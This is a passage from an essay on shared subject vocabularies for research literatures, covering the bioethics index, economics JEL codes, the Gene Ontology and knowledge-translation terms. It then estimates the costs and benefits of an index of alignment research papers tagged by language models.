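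The same update removed the code that marked records as part of the bioethics subset. The National Library of Medicine's *Search Strategy Used to Create the PubMed Bioethics Filter* is still available to copy and adapt, but its first term is this code. A copied search will therefore miss any record that only the code would have found. Old records stay in PubMed after a specialist index closes, but they become harder to retrieve as a group.

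### What survived

Part of the vocabulary survives in MeSH. The Kennedy staff had regularly recommended new headings to the NLM, and *A four-part working bibliography of neuroethics* notes that MeSH contains ethics terms developed for BIOETHICSLINE. The old filter's search strategy shows some of the range of moral concepts with MeSH headings, including "medical futility", "commodification" and "beginning of human life", though it doesn't show which headings came from Georgetown. These terms are still useful, but software now does the first round of MEDLINE indexing, and the bioethics specialists who used to read the documents and choose the terms are no longer involved.

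The German Reference Centre for Ethics in the Life Sciences (DRZE) also carried on some of the work. In 1999 it brought together five institutes, including the Kennedy Institute, to build a thesaurus in English, German and French. The thesaurus has 2,947 descriptors, about four times as many as the Kennedy thesaurus had in 1999, partly because it also covers animals, agriculture and the environment. The editors developed the three language versions in parallel instead of translating one into the others, so that each would contain the terms people use in that language's debates.

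DRZE's concordances cover both the Kennedy thesaurus and the Euroethics Thesaurus. The Euroethics Thesaurus is no longer being developed, but its terms are still useful for finding records indexed with them. Making a concordance takes much less work than indexing the old records again, and it helps keep a small vocabulary usable if its funding ends.

### Easier searching and a changed field

BIOETHICSLINE was meant to encourage philosophers, theologians and lawyers to look at the medical and scientific literature, and to give medical readers references to laws, court decisions, and philosophical and religious writing, according to a grant abstract on Grantome. Georgetown University Library says that the Kennedy library was highly influential in shaping bioethics, and Bioethics Today credits it with having defined the field's literature from the beginning. But Georgetown owned the library,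 the Bioethics Today piece is an admiring blog post, and neither source includes any measurements.

No published study appears to have tested whether the index increased citation or collaboration between the disciplines of bioethics.

There is better evidence that the shared index improved searching, though most of it concerns coverage. The 22,600 added citations let PubMed users find more articles. PubMed was still incomplete, since the neuroethics bibliography puts its overlap with databases such as the *Philosopher's Index* at only 50% to 60%.

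Rauprich, Nolte and Vollmann found much less overlap when they ran two bioethics searches in PubMed and BELIT, the German centre's database, one on the concept of health and disease and the other on paying for fertility treatment. Droste and Lysdahl, in *Rauprich 2010*, report that each search found several hundred items, but the results from the two databases overlapped by only 3% and 4%. This suggests that a specialist database still offered much that PubMed did not. Some of the difference may have come from the searches, because BELIT could handle only simple queries and worked best when searched in both German and English. Combining descriptors with ordinary words gave the best results, as in the medical tests of subject headings.

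It would be hard to isolate the index's effect on the field as a whole. The Kennedy Institute started an annual bioethics course for health professionals in 1975, which soon attracted philosophers, theologians and policymakers. The institute also produced the *Encyclopedia of Bioethics*, and two of its scholars, Tom Beauchamp and James Childress, wrote a standard textbook. If doctors and philosophers cited each other more often in 1990 than in 1975, any of these could be the reason, as could the growing number of hospital cases that raised legal and moral questions.

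The 2001 merger offers a cleaner test, because thousands of existing articles entered MEDLINE at about the same time. Researchers could count how often medical journals cited those articles before and after the merger, and compare the change with that for articles of the same age already in MEDLINE. Suppose citations of the added articles rose from 1,000 in the three years before the merger to 1,200 in the three years after, while citations of the comparison group fell by 10%, from 4,000 to 3,600. Without the merger, citations of the added articles would presumably also have fallen by about 10%, to 900. The estimated effect would be 300 extra citations, an increase of a third.

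Such a study would measure the effect of joining a large, well-known database, but would provide little evidence about the thesaurus. Researchers would also need to identify the added articles. They could start with the bioethics code, but the NLM has removed it from PubMed, so they would probably need an archived copy of the data from before December 2021.

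## Shared classification in economics, genetics and health research

The bioethics index depended on one institute and one main funder, and it closed when the funding ended. Economists, geneticists and health researchers have also needed shared terms, but they had different amounts of money and authority to establish them. A professional association set the terms in economics, and a group of databases set them in genetics. In one branch of health research, nobody had the power to set them. The outcomes differ enough to suggest what a shared vocabulary needs.

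### Economists and the fight over "theory"

Economics was never split in the way machine morality seems to be. Most American economists looked to one body, the American Economic Association (AEA), but they couldn't agree on how to divide their subject. The AEA had grouped articles and book reviews under topic headings since the first issue of its *American Economic Review* in 1911, but the headings were in no logical order.

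The Second World War forced the AEA to work harder on a classification. *A History of the JEL Codes*, a two-part account from the Institute for New Economic Thinking, describes how the US government set up a punched-card register of scientists in 1940 and needed a checklist of subjects for each discipline. Proposals for economics ranged from an unsorted list of 36 subjects to a hierarchy modelled on Linnaeus's classification of living things. The AEA's executive committee rejected the hierarchy as too complex but couldn't agree on an alternative. Carl Brigham, the psychologist responsible for the checklist, ended up with two lists, one of 200 problems that economists studied and one of goods, from potatoes to explosives. The lists suited officials looking for an expert on a particular good, such as zinc, but they didn't cover the discipline, so in 1942 the AEA made its own scheme with 20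 categories.

Conflicts like this continued for decades. In *Classifying economics*, Cherrier (2017) lists civil servants, journalists, publishers, librarians and the military among the users whose demands contradicted one another.

The longest dispute was over whether "theory" is a field. According to the second part of INET's *A History of the JEL Codes*, Fritz Machlup argued in the 1950s for a separate category of abstract theory, with data and statistical methods classified elsewhere. Bernard Haley, who edited the *American Economic Review*, wanted each category to include both theoretical and empirical work on its subject. Haley's scheme mostly won, but "theory" went back into the title of one category. In 1967 Richard Ruggles objected that many economists did both kinds of work and suggested that the AEA might eventually abolish theory as a major category, but the AEA kept a theory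 group.

John Pencavel, editor of the *Journal of Economic Literature*, led the last major revision, from 1988 to 1990. His team set out to combine theoretical and empirical work but, after consulting other economists, divided most subjects into theoretical and empirical subclasses. It later merged nearly all of these. The scheme published in 1991 spread the old theory category across about 40 places. The American Economic Association's *JEL Classification System / EconLit Subject Descriptors* still has separate codes for theory (D11) and empirical analysis (D12) in consumer economics.

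Economists argued about whether to classify a paper by its subject or its method. Anyone building a thesaurus of machine morality would face the same choice, since "value alignment" is a problem and "inverse reinforcement learning" is a method for working on it.

### How the codes spread

JEL codes, named after the *Journal of Economic Literature*, consist of a letter and up to two digits. For instance, A14 (sociology of economics) belongs to A1 (general economics), which belongs to A (general economics and teaching). The system uses 20 letters and has more than 850 subclasses.

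ISKO's *Journal of Economic Literature codes classification system (JEL)* describes how the codes became the standard. The AEA introduced them in its new journal in 1969 and used them to index the wider literature in what later became the EconLit database. Almost all major publishers now have journals that use them. Authors usually propose codes for their own papers, and editors or EconLit's staff may change them. Working-paper sites let readers browse by code, and the AEA sorts its job advertisements by code too.

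Economists therefore have reasons besides literature searching to know the codes. INET's *Economic fields as historical objects* observes that students learn early to classify papers and colleagues by field, and later recruit and review by field too. But the codes are optional on SSRN, a large preprint site, and most of the leading journals that ISKO checked gave authors no explicit guidance on choosing them.

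The classification also comes with a paid product, EconLit. The American Economic Association's *Financial Statements and Supplementary Information* puts EconLit's cost in 2025 at $719,152, three quarters of it for salaries and benefits. The AEA received $4,773,874 in licence fees that year. The income statement doesn't show how much came from EconLit, but about 15% of the fees would have covered EconLit's direct costs. Pencavel wrote in 2008 that the AEA had used EconLit's revenue to keep its journals cheap and to start new ones.

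### How consistently economists use them

Kosnik (2016), in *A Survey of JEL Codes*, compared two sets of codes for the same 970 articles. From 1990 to 2008 the *American Economic Review* printed the codes that authors had chosen, while EconLit's records carried codes assigned later by editorial staff. The two sets differed for 43% of the articles.

Kosnik also reports that the broad categories (the letters alone) differed for 52% of articles. The two figures can't both be right, because two identical sets of full codes always have identical letters.

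Her counts for 16 of the letters allow a better comparison. Authors and editors made 1,204 of the same assignments, while editors made another 553 and authors another 358. Hooper's measure of agreement between indexers is then

1,204 / (1,204 + 553 + 358) = 57%

Funk and Reid found 48.2% agreement on topical headings in MEDLINE, where indexers chose from thousands of headings. Economists choosing among 16 letters agreed only slightly more. Some of the disagreement may be deliberate. Kosnik suggests that editors wanted to attract readers from several fields, while authors wanted to reach close colleagues. Agreement was highest for international economics and lowest for mathematical and quantitative methods, which authors used much more often than editors did. The 1991 revision evidently did not end the old confusion between subject and method.

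From 2009 the two sets of codes were identical for every paper. Authors and editors are very unlikely to have suddenly begun choosing the same codes every time, and Kosnik attributes the change to an effort by the journal to align them.

The codes are also awkward for some topics that cross fields. The influence of psychology on decisions has separate codes with nearly identical titles under microeconomics (D91), macroeconomics (E71) and finance (G41), so someone interested in the general question has to know all three.

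There is little sign that a shared classification scheme draws distant fields together. Kosnik mapped 15,514 articles published in five leading journals between 1969 and 2014 and found business economics far from most other research, even though it has its own letter in the scheme, like any other field. General journals publish little business economics, so its distance is weak evidence. The map also relied on how often editors gave one paper two codes, so it partly shows how editors classify.

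### One vocabulary for genes

Biologists keep separate gene databases for yeast, flies, mice and many other organisms, but related genes often do the same job in very different species. If one database called that job "translation" and another called it "protein synthesis", a search for either term would miss the genes listed under the other. The Gene Ontology (GO) has given these databases a common vocabulary since the late 1990s.

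Aleksander, Balhoff and colleagues (2025), in *The Gene Ontology knowledgebase in 2026*, explain how it works. Each term has a definition and a permanent number, and describes one of three things:

- a molecular function, such as attaching to DNA to control other genes
- a cellular component, such as the mitochondrion, where a gene's product acts
- a biological process, such as copying DNA, to which many gene products contribute

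Links between terms record that one is a type or part of another, so a search for a broad function can include the narrower ones.

Curators then attach terms to genes. Each annotation records a function, location or role of a gene's product and includes a code for the kind of evidence behind it. Some codes indicate experimental evidence. IBA means that curators inferred the function from related genes, and IEA means that software inferred it. Biologists can therefore exclude annotations without experimental support. MEDLINE records show whether software or a person chose the headings, but not what in the article justifies each one.

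The IBA annotations depend on a single vocabulary. If experiments show that a mouse gene and a related fish gene both help to repair DNA, curators can mark this function on the family tree at the two genes' common ancestor. The related human gene then inherits the function unless there is reason to think it was lost. This would be much harder if mouse and fish researchers had described the function in different terms. Experiments on human genes alone gave annotations for 68% of human protein-coding genes, while the first version of the inferred set covered 82% and the second covers 84%. This is the clearest measured benefit in any of the three cases, although it is partly due to the family trees.

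In July 2025 GO had 39,906 terms and 1,135,364 annotations supported by experiments, from over 185,000 papers. These annotations had increased by 14% since late 2022. (Aleksander and colleagues give 12%, apparently because they divided by the later total.) The vocabulary shrank over the same period, as the consortium added 768 terms and retired 4,173, about a tenth of the total. Many of the retired terms were redundant, too specific or inconsistently used.

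GO has explicit rules for retiring terms. A retired term keeps its number and, where possible, points to a replacement. Curators review the annotations that used it. This took over 2,000 checks when the consortium replaced one group of terms about proteins that bind to histones, which are the proteins DNA winds around. Every release stays in a public archive, so researchers can repeat an old analysis with the vocabulary of the time.

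Maintaining the Gene Ontology (GO) takes a lot of skilled work. *The Gene Ontology Resource* credits the structure of the vocabulary to 20 years' work by "a small team of ontology developers", who are both biologists and specialists in representing knowledge. Many more people make the annotations, and the 2025 paper has more than 130 authors. The US National Human Genome Research Institute has long funded the core project, while the member databases pay many of the curators from their own grants. The consortium's papers describe GO's contents in far more detail than its budget, and the total cost would be hard to work out because so many institutions share it.

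In one test, language models wrote plausible definitions with subtle errors that only the more expert curators noticed. The consortium has since deployed an AI agent to help research and create terms, along with separate tools that check the agent's changes. It was still evaluating this arrangement in 2025.

Biologists use GO mainly because their analysis software uses it. For example, an experiment might show that 300 genes are unusually active in a tumour. If 500 of the 20,000 genes tested have the term "DNA repair", we would expect 300 × 500 / 20,000 = 7.5 of the 300 to have it by chance. Finding 30 would suggest that DNA repair matters in that tumour. GO is the standard vocabulary for this kind of analysis, and *The Gene Ontology resource*, an earlier update, reports that more than 100,000 publications had cited GO.

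Those citations show that biologists find GO useful, but not that fly and mouse researchers read each other's papers more than they used to. GO also describes genes, using papers only as evidence. A shared GO term connects two papers about the same function in different species, even if neither cites the other.

### A hundred terms for using research

Knowledge translation means getting research findings into medical practice and health policy. Nurses, doctors, sociologists and policy researchers all study it, and its name varies by country. American nurses wrote about "research utilization", Canadians about "knowledge transfer", and Australians about the "know-do gap".

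McKibbon, Lokker and colleagues (2010), in *A cross-sectional study of the number and frequency of terms*, collected 100 terms equivalent or closely related to "knowledge translation". Separately, two of the researchers classified 2,603 articles that 12 journals published in 2006. They chose six of the journals because they expected many relevant articles, and picked the other six at random from journals where they expected few. Working independently and then settling their differences, they judged 581 of the articles (22%) to be about knowledge translation. A program then looked for the 100 terms in the titles and abstracts of the 2,594 articles that MEDLINE had indexed.

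Only 46 of the terms appeared anywhere, and "knowledge translation" was not one of them. Those that did appear were little help in a search. "Implementation", one of the better ones, was in about 31 of the 579 relevant articles and 32 of the others, a recall of 5% and a precision of 49%. "Use" was more common in the articles that were not about knowledge translation.

The study somewhat exaggerates the confusion. Its 100 terms include "impact", "policy" and "patient safety", which are not synonyms. Its definition of knowledge translation was also very broad, covering patient education and many studies of the quality of care, where researchers had little reason to use a special term. The count of 54 missing terms may also be too high, because the program found no use of the word "impact" in any of the 2,594 titles and abstracts, which is very hard to believe of medical journals. Still, the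 field's own name was missing from a year of 12 journals, so it clearly had a problem with its vocabulary.

Several groups tried to standardize the terms used in knowledge translation. The Canadian Institutes of Health Research, a major funder, published a definition. McKibbon and colleagues put their terms on a public wiki and urged authors, funders and editors to promote a small set of them. They also wanted the large databases to review their indexing, which had few terms for the subject. In 2014 *Towards a common terminology* proposed a simplified framework for describing methods of promoting evidence. But none of these groups could require anyone to adopt its terms, and *Engaging With a Wiki Related to Knowledge Translation* notes that even funding agencies defined knowledge translation differently.

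Later papers give little sign that usage converged. In 2017 *How Do Clinicians Learn About Knowledge Translation?* needed nine search terms to find online courses on the subject. *Sustaining Knowledge Translation Practices* (2022) found writers on health policy still using "translation" as a synonym for "transfer", "exchange" and "mobilisation". A year later *Situating the KTA gap in clinical research* also described the multiple terms as a problem, but relied on a count from 2006. Repeating the count by McKibbon and colleagues on recent articles from the same journals would be the best test. A few terms may now dominate, even though the others survive.

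### Conditions that went with success

| | Economics | Genetics | Knowledge translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides on terms | The AEA | A consortium of databases | Nobody |
| Who assigns them | Authors, editors and database staff | Trained curators, and software | Authors, in their own words |
| Who pays | The AEA, which sells access to EconLit | Public grants and member databases | Separate research projects |
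| Where people need them | Journals and job advertisements | Gene databases and analysis software | Nowhere in particular |
| How terms change | Official revisions, with a guide from old codes to new | Retired terms point to replacements | New terms appear and old ones remain |
| Measured result | Standard codes, but only 57% agreement on broad fields | Annotations for 84% of human protein-coding genes | 46 of 100 terms in use in 2006, and little sign of convergence since |

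The clearest difference is that economists and geneticists encounter the shared terms during other work they care about, such as submitting a paper or analysing an experiment, whereas a health researcher could ignore the wiki without consequence. But people who are required to use shared terms may still use them inconsistently, as the economists' codes show. GO's information is better partly because trained curators make or review many of its annotations.

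Both successful schemes also have paid staff and a way to change terms while keeping old records findable. These conditions may be necessary but are probably not sufficient. The bioethics index had expert staff and a sensible method for trying out new terms, but it still closed. Authors never had to use its vocabulary, and it had no income like EconLit's.

Agreement about what the terms describe seems to matter less than one might expect. Economists argued over "theory" for decades, but their codes still became the standard because the AEA could end each round of the argument by publishing a list. Geneticists had an easier task because they can often settle by experiment whether a protein attaches to DNA, though even they had to decide whether a chemical reaction counts as a biological process.

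Three cases can't show which of these conditions caused success. Four yes-or-no conditions can combine in 16 ways, and in these cases three of them, paid staff, rules for change and required use, occur together or not at all. Success may also have produced some of the conditions, since nobody would have paid for EconLit or built software around GO if they had been useless. Economics started with a single discipline and a dominant association, so the success of its codes is weak evidence that a shared classification can join communities that barely know each other.

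Terms about values are likely to cause more disputes than terms about genes, because no experiment can settle what counts as a value. Indexers don't always need to settle such questions. Two philosophers who disagree about whether a machine can be a moral agent are still writing about the same subject, so both papers can have the same descriptor. Problems arise when a definition favors one side of a dispute. If "value learning" covered only moral values, for example, researchers who distinguish moral preferences from other preferences differently would have good reason to reject the term.

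## What a shared index would cost and gain alignment research

Alignment research has no equivalent of the economists' codes or the Gene Ontology, but volunteers and small teams have built several large collections of papers. Because these collections exist and language models can now tag papers for a few cents each, a shared index would cost much less per record than the bioethics index did. Nearly all of the money would pay people to check tags and revise definitions. The benefits are much harder to estimate than the costs.

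### Indexes that already exist

The *AI Alignment Research Dataset* is a collection of 14,271 documents, including papers, forum posts, blogs, newsletters and videos. It came from a study in which Kirchner and colleagues mapped alignment research with embeddings. According to their post *A descriptive not prescriptive overview of current AI* (2022), they started with an existing bibliography from early 2020 and added articles by hand, leaving out anything doubtful. They hoped others would use the dataset for semantic search, which finds texts with a similar meaning even if the words differ.

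The dataset keeps the tags and categories that came with each document, but has no subject terms of its own to connect an arXiv category with a forum tag. Volunteers maintain the dataset, and its downloadable copy was out of date by 2026. One maintainer admitted to being the main bottleneck.

An incomplete collection can also create false gaps between areas of research. Kirchner and colleagues found that theoretical work on alignment looked largely disconnected from applied work. When they added papers found by their classifier, the gap between theory and work on agents partly filled in.

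The *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* is a manual review that sorts about 800 links into roughly 70 research agendas. Its compilers spent about two hours on each entry. According to its *Methodology* page, they used language models to filter over 3,000 links and assign them to agendas. The models systematically missed things, so the team went through a more cautiously filtered list by hand and reclassified the papers. They also asked a model to update their taxonomy to fit the new papers, but the results weren't very good. They expect the field to outgrow manual reviews eventually.

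The most ambitious recent attempt is the 2026 database of nearly 4,000 papers. Its builder, a former quantitative trader new to AI safety, wanted summaries short enough for an AI system to take in all of them and choose which papers to read in full. The database grew in three steps:

1. Claude searched for AI safety papers and existing lists of them, which produced about 350 papers.
2. The builder collected every paper that cited at least three of those, about 8,000 in all.
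3. Claude models picked out the papers that they were confident were about AI safety, about 3,000, and then read, summarised and tagged them.

The builder warns that this method favours papers related to the original 350 and misses most blog posts and anything else outside the citation system. Coverage of 2020 and 2021 is probably thinner too. Commenters pointed out that the database had nothing from the online journal *Distill* and too few forum posts. One objected that the "adversarial robustness" category was too broad and should be divided by type of attack.

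Either of the last two steps could easily exclude work on machine ethics. If Gabriel's article on value alignment were among the 350, a philosophy paper that cited it would still need to cite two more from the same list. A model might then classify the paper as ethics instead of safety. A shared index would therefore need a second set of starting papers from machine ethics, and a definition of its scope that did not depend on the word "safety".

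Hand tagging can also work on a modest scale if an institution supports it. ETO maintains AGORA, a collection of AI laws, standards and other governance documents, which its analysts and annotators tag by theme.

### About $12 a record

If an index adds 5,000 papers a year, the cost of tagging them by machine depends mainly on how much of each paper the model reads. According to its *Pricing* page, Anthropic charges by the token, a unit of text slightly shorter than a word on average, and gives a 50% discount for large jobs that can wait. Anthropic estimates that a typical research PDF takes about 125,000 tokens. The table's figures also include an assumed 5,000 tokens for the vocabulary and instructions, and 2,000 for the model's reasoning and answer.

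| What the model reads | Model | Cost per paper | Cost of 5,000 papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Title and abstract (400 tokens) | Claude Haiku 5.5 | $0.0008 | $4 |
| Extracted text (15,000 tokens) | Claude Haiku 5.5 | $0.0015 | $8 |
| PDF (125,000 tokens) | Claude Haiku 5.5 | $0.035 | $175 |
| PDF (125,000 tokens) | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | $0.14 | $700 |
| PDF (125,000 tokens) | Claude Fable 5.2 | $0.56 | $2,800 |

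For example, Sonnet 5.5 costs $1 per million tokens read and $5 per million written at the discounted rate, so one PDF costs

130,000 × $1 / 1,000,000 + 2,000 × $5 / 1,000,000 = $0.13 + $0.01 = $0.14

Haiku's price is five times as high for prompts over 100,000 tokens, which is why extracting the text first saves so much. Willison (2026) also found in *Introducing Claude Haiku 5.5* that this model splits the same text into about 25% more tokens than its predecessor, so the estimates for Haiku may be somewhat low. Even with a much larger error, tagging would be a small part of the budget.

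The rest is mostly labour. The next table uses a rate of $60 an hour for everyone, including overheads. The hours are guesses, but they are easy to replace with better ones.

| Item | Assumption | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Machine tagging | PDFs read by Sonnet 5.5 | $700 |
| Human checks | 500 papers, two people, 15 minutes each | $15,000 |
| Vocabulary editor | 400 hours | $24,000 |
| Advisers from different fields | ten people, 10 hours each | $6,000 |
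| Software for collecting papers | 200 hours of maintenance | $12,000 |
| Hosting | website, storage and backups | $2,000 |
| Total | | $59,700 |

This comes to $11.94 a record ($59,700 / 5,000). The first year would cost about twice as much, because somebody would have to write the vocabulary (perhaps 1,000 hours, or $60,000) and a model would have to tag 20,000 older papers (about $2,800).

The bioethics contract cost about $270 a record, or perhaps $90 if indexing took a third of the money. The alignment index would therefore be between 7 and 23 times cheaper per record, before allowing for inflation since 2005. Machine tagging explains only part of the difference. If people tagged all 5,000 papers, at half an hour each, it would take 2,500 hours and cost $150,000. The total would rise to $194,000, or about $39 a record, still well below the bioethics figures. The bioethics contract also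 paid for more than indexing, and most alignment papers are free online.

The total cost hardly depends on the number of papers. Indexing 50,000 a year would add only $6,300 for tagging, and the cost per record would fall to $1.32. Indexing 1,000 a year would cost about $59 a record. In either case, somebody would have to fund about half a full-time job every year.

Saving money on checking would be a mistake. One commenter on the 2025 review found that three papers in a single entry had correct links but apparently invented titles, and that a critique listed there did not seem to exist. These errors got through even though the review's compilers had watched the models closely and asked dozens of researchers to look over the draft.

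A sample of 500 papers would measure tagging accuracy fairly well, with a margin of error of about three percentage points if 85% of them had the right tags. But if only 50 of the 500 came from machine ethics, the margin for that field would be about ten points. Checking 250 papers from each side of the split would be better, since the margin for each would be about 4.4 points. But checking only a tenth of the papers would leave most mistakes in place. If 15% of papers were wrongly tagged, about 675 of the 4,500 unchecked papers would have errors.

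### Time saved

The most predictable benefit is easier searching. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* is a close reading of 172 papers on value alignment. A database search supplied 128 of them, and the other 44, about a quarter, came from reference lists. A search of a good index might have found many of these 44 directly, though not any outside its coverage.

If researchers' time is valued at $60 an hour, the index would have to save them about 995 hours a year to pay for itself. If it saved 40 hours per literature review, it would need to be used for 25 reviews a year. This seems achievable, since many teams have recently screened overlapping sets of alignment papers by hand. But researchers already have free tools, and a $60,000 index may save little time beyond what the 2026 database does.

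### Fish oil and Raynaud's syndrome

A larger benefit would be finding ideas in one literature that solve problems in another. The standard example comes from Don Swanson, an information scientist at the University of Chicago. In 1986 he compared research on dietary fish oil with research on Raynaud's syndrome, in which small blood vessels in the fingers and toes tighten too much in the cold.

Papers on fish oil reported that it made blood less viscous, made platelets less likely to clump and helped blood vessels relax. Papers on Raynaud's syndrome reported that patients often had unusually viscous blood, platelets that clumped easily and vessels that tightened too readily. The two literatures didn't cite each other. Swanson combined them and suggested that fish oil might help people with Raynaud's syndrome, which apparently nobody had proposed in print. He called such conclusions "undiscovered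 public knowledge" because the pieces were published but nobody had put them together.

The argument has the form "A affects B, and B affects C, so A may affect C". It can easily fail, because the effect on B may be too small to matter, or A may have other effects that cancel it out.

In a small controlled trial published in 1989, DiGiacomo, Kremer and Shah gave patients either fish oil or olive oil and then had them put their hands in cold water. Among patients whose Raynaud's had no underlying disease, the cold stopped triggering attacks in 5 of 11 on fish oil, compared with 1 of 9 on olive oil. Patients whose Raynaud's came from another disease did not benefit. The result supports Swanson's idea for one group, but 20 patients are far too few to establish a treatment.

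Swanson used the same method in 1988 to suggest that a lack of magnesium contributes to migraine. Of two placebo-controlled trials of magnesium published in 1996, one found fewer attacks and the other found no benefit. Swanson claimed only that his method could produce hypotheses worth testing, and this example supports that claim.

Indexing can help with this kind of search. In 2004 Padmini Srinivasan used the subject headings on MEDLINE records to rediscover several of Swanson's connections by computer. However, it is much easier to rediscover a known connection than to recognise a new one among thousands of useless suggestions. An index with 300 topics has 300 × 299 / 2 = 44,850 pairs. Suppose 45 of these pairs contain a valuable connection, and a program detects 80% of them but also flags 5% of the rest. It would produce 36 good suggestions and about 2,240 bad ones, so fewer than one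 in 60 would be worth following up. The budget above doesn't include the time experts would need to sort them.

### A candidate in machine morality

Combining conflicting values is a promising subject for this approach because several fields work on it under different names. Philosophers who study moral uncertainty ask what to do when plausible moral theories conflict. Engineers ask how to train one model on feedback from people who disagree. Economists and political theorists have studied voting rules for centuries.

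One link between moral philosophy and alignment research is the Borda count, a voting rule that gives an option one point for every option a voter ranks below it. In their book *Moral Uncertainty* (2020), MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord defend a version of this rule for combining moral theories that only rank options. In 2023, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell showed that standard training on human preferences implicitly uses the Borda count when people disagree for reasons the data don't record.

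A well-known weakness of the Borda count is that adding a duplicate option can change the winner. Suppose 100 people rank three answers from a chatbot. Seventy prefer A to B and B to C, while thirty prefer B to C and C to A, so A wins. If we add a fourth answer that says the same as C, and everybody ranks the two equally, B wins instead.

| Answers | Points for A | Points for B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
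| A, B and C | 70 × 2 = 140 | 70 × 1 + 30 × 2 = 130 | A |
| A, B, C and a copy of C | 70 × 3 = 210 | 70 × 2 + 30 × 3 = 230 | B |
| The same, with C and its copy counting half each | 70 × 2 = 140 | 70 × 1 + 30 × 2 = 130 | A |

The same 70% still prefer A to B, but the copy makes B win. The last row shows the remedy. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord proposed weighting options so that splitting one into several similar ones doesn't change the result. In 2025 Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang proposed a closely related solution for preference training, which gives less weight to answers that resemble others.

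These papers are evidence that researchers in two literatures have faced the same problem and found similar solutions, but not that an index would have helped. Alignment researchers found the connection to voting theory without one, and nobody knows whether a descriptor such as "aggregating conflicting values" would have led them to it sooner. The philosophers' work may contain other useful results that engineers haven't noticed, or the reverse. For example, a decision can seem to matter more under one moral theory than under another, and philosophers have written a lot about whether such stakes can be compared. Raters also differ in how strongly they feel, but it is unclear whether the philosophers' proposals would work on real feedback data.

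There is some evidence of a gap around value conflicts. In a 2026 study of AI safety and AI ethics papers, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found that the risks of misunderstanding conflicts between values appeared almost only in ethics papers, although both fields study how to learn human values. One of the two researchers assigned all the categories from titles and abstracts, so this finding could partly reflect the papers' wording, and it is weak evidence about machine ethics.

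A small, fairly cheap trial could test whether the index helps researchers find useful papers outside their own field. All the researchers could receive the same question about conflicting values, and half could use the index while the rest used their normal tools. Judges who didn't know who had used the index could then count how many such papers each person found.

### Can categories keep up with a young field?

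In *Sorting Things Out* (1999), Geoffrey Bowker and Susan Leigh Star argue that forms, databases and habits come to depend on a classification, and its users stop noticing that somebody chose the categories. The categories are then hard to revise, even after the subject has changed.

Alignment research changes so quickly that a thesaurus that had fixed the 2023 review's categories would already look dated. Gavin, who helped compile that review, wrote that active research agendas had changed completely in five years. The 2023 taxonomy included "value learning", but the 2025 review has no agenda with that name. The team also replaced its main division, between understanding and controlling AI systems, with one between methods that look inside a model and methods that don't. They describe the current taxonomy as specific to one year.

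Cheap tagging removes part of this problem. After changing a definition, the editor could have a model retag a collection of 25,000 papers for about $3,500. The index could keep the old tags alongside the new ones so that earlier searches still work. Gavin also complained that the field had almost no common knowledge of what researchers had renamed or abandoned. A thesaurus with dated changes would provide that knowledge.

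Changing people's habits would be harder. If funders began to organise grants by descriptor, researchers would describe their work in those terms, and new ideas that fitted none of them might suffer. As a precaution, indexers could leave a paper without a specific term. The annotators for *Structuring the Space of Sociotechnical Alignment* began with 25 free-form labels of their own and could mark a paper "underspecified" if its abstract gave no clear alignment target. If such papers accumulated, the editor would see where the vocabulary needed work.

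### Who writes the definitions?

Bowker and Star also argue that every classification makes some things visible and hides others. They describe how nurses in Iowa drew up a detailed list of nursing tasks so that hospitals would recognise work that had gone unrecorded. But the list could also help managers monitor nurses and cut their hours. The nurses wrote it themselves, so putting the right people in charge did not remove the risk.

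Definitions in alignment research are just as open to dispute. *Technical AI safety research taxonomy attempt 2025*, by a postdoctoral researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, puts inverse reinforcement learning, human feedback and constitutional AI (training a model to follow written principles) under "value learning and specification". The 2025 review groups constitutional AI with written rules for models and lists assistants that learn people's preferences as a separate agenda. Value learning looks like a major field in the first taxonomy but is almost invisible in the second, so a funder's view of what is neglected could depend on which one they used.

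A panel of advisers from several fields would help, but whoever pays the editor would still have influence. A better safeguard is to let each field keep its own categories. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh made separate lists of risks for AI ethics (60 categories) and AI safety (56). They labelled each paper once with its own field's list and once with the two lists combined, then looked for papers that received categories from the other field. An index could do the same with terms from machine ethics and value learning, which would show the overlap without making either field adopt the other's definitions. Someone would still have to decide which papers belong to which field.

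### Would better search make fixed terms unnecessary?

Semantic search can already match many synonyms without a thesaurus. A language model can also read summaries of a whole collection. At 200 tokens each, summaries of 4,000 papers would take 800,000 tokens, which fits within Claude Sonnet 5.5's million-token limit. At Anthropic's prices, loading them would cost about $2, and rereading them for each further question would cost about 8 cents, as long as they stayed in temporary storage. That would probably be enough for a student who wanted ten good papers on conflicting values.

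This is a serious objection to a large thesaurus. Hundreds of carefully defined terms would add little for most readers, and the editor's time is the largest item in the budget. The limit on how much a model can read at once is likely to matter less as models improve, even though 25,000 summaries would take 5 million tokens today.

Fixed terms are still better for counting. Semantic search ranks papers by similarity, but the ranking has no natural cutoff between papers about value learning and the rest. Changing the model can also change the ranking, so a researcher who repeats a search two years later may get different papers without knowing why. To measure whether machine ethics and value learning are growing closer, researchers need to know which papers belong to each field and need a record of any change in how the fields are defined.

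A few dozen terms would probably be enough. The most useful project may therefore be a well-maintained open collection with good semantic search and a small tagging vocabulary. A model can tag papers and summarize them in the same pass, so nobody would have to choose between the two.

### Bridging AI safety and AI ethics

Some researchers have proposed more direct ways to bring the AI safety and AI ethics communities together, and parts of these proposals could also apply to machine ethics and value learning.

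Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh distinguish four ways of handling the tensions between safety and ethics. In radical confrontation, each side tries to discredit the other. In disengagement, people avoid the disagreement, often by saying they want to focus on technical work. In compartmentalised coexistence, the two sides share conferences but divide the subject, with one handling fairness and the other alignment. Critical bridging, which Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh favour, means looking for shared problems while stating openly where the two sides disagree.

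They recommend structured disagreement as part of critical bridging, which could include formal debates, workshops where each side challenges the other, and joint attempts to make an AI system misbehave. The case for it is that avoiding disagreements leaves them unresolved. People who never discuss their differences tend to keep crude ideas of each other, such as that everyone in safety cares only about the distant future, or that ethics is only about fair algorithms. When the fields merely coexist, problems on the boundary between them can also go unaddressed, and one field can reinvent the other's concepts without citing it. Unlike structured disagreement, hasty arguments on social media tend to harden both sides and put off newcomers.

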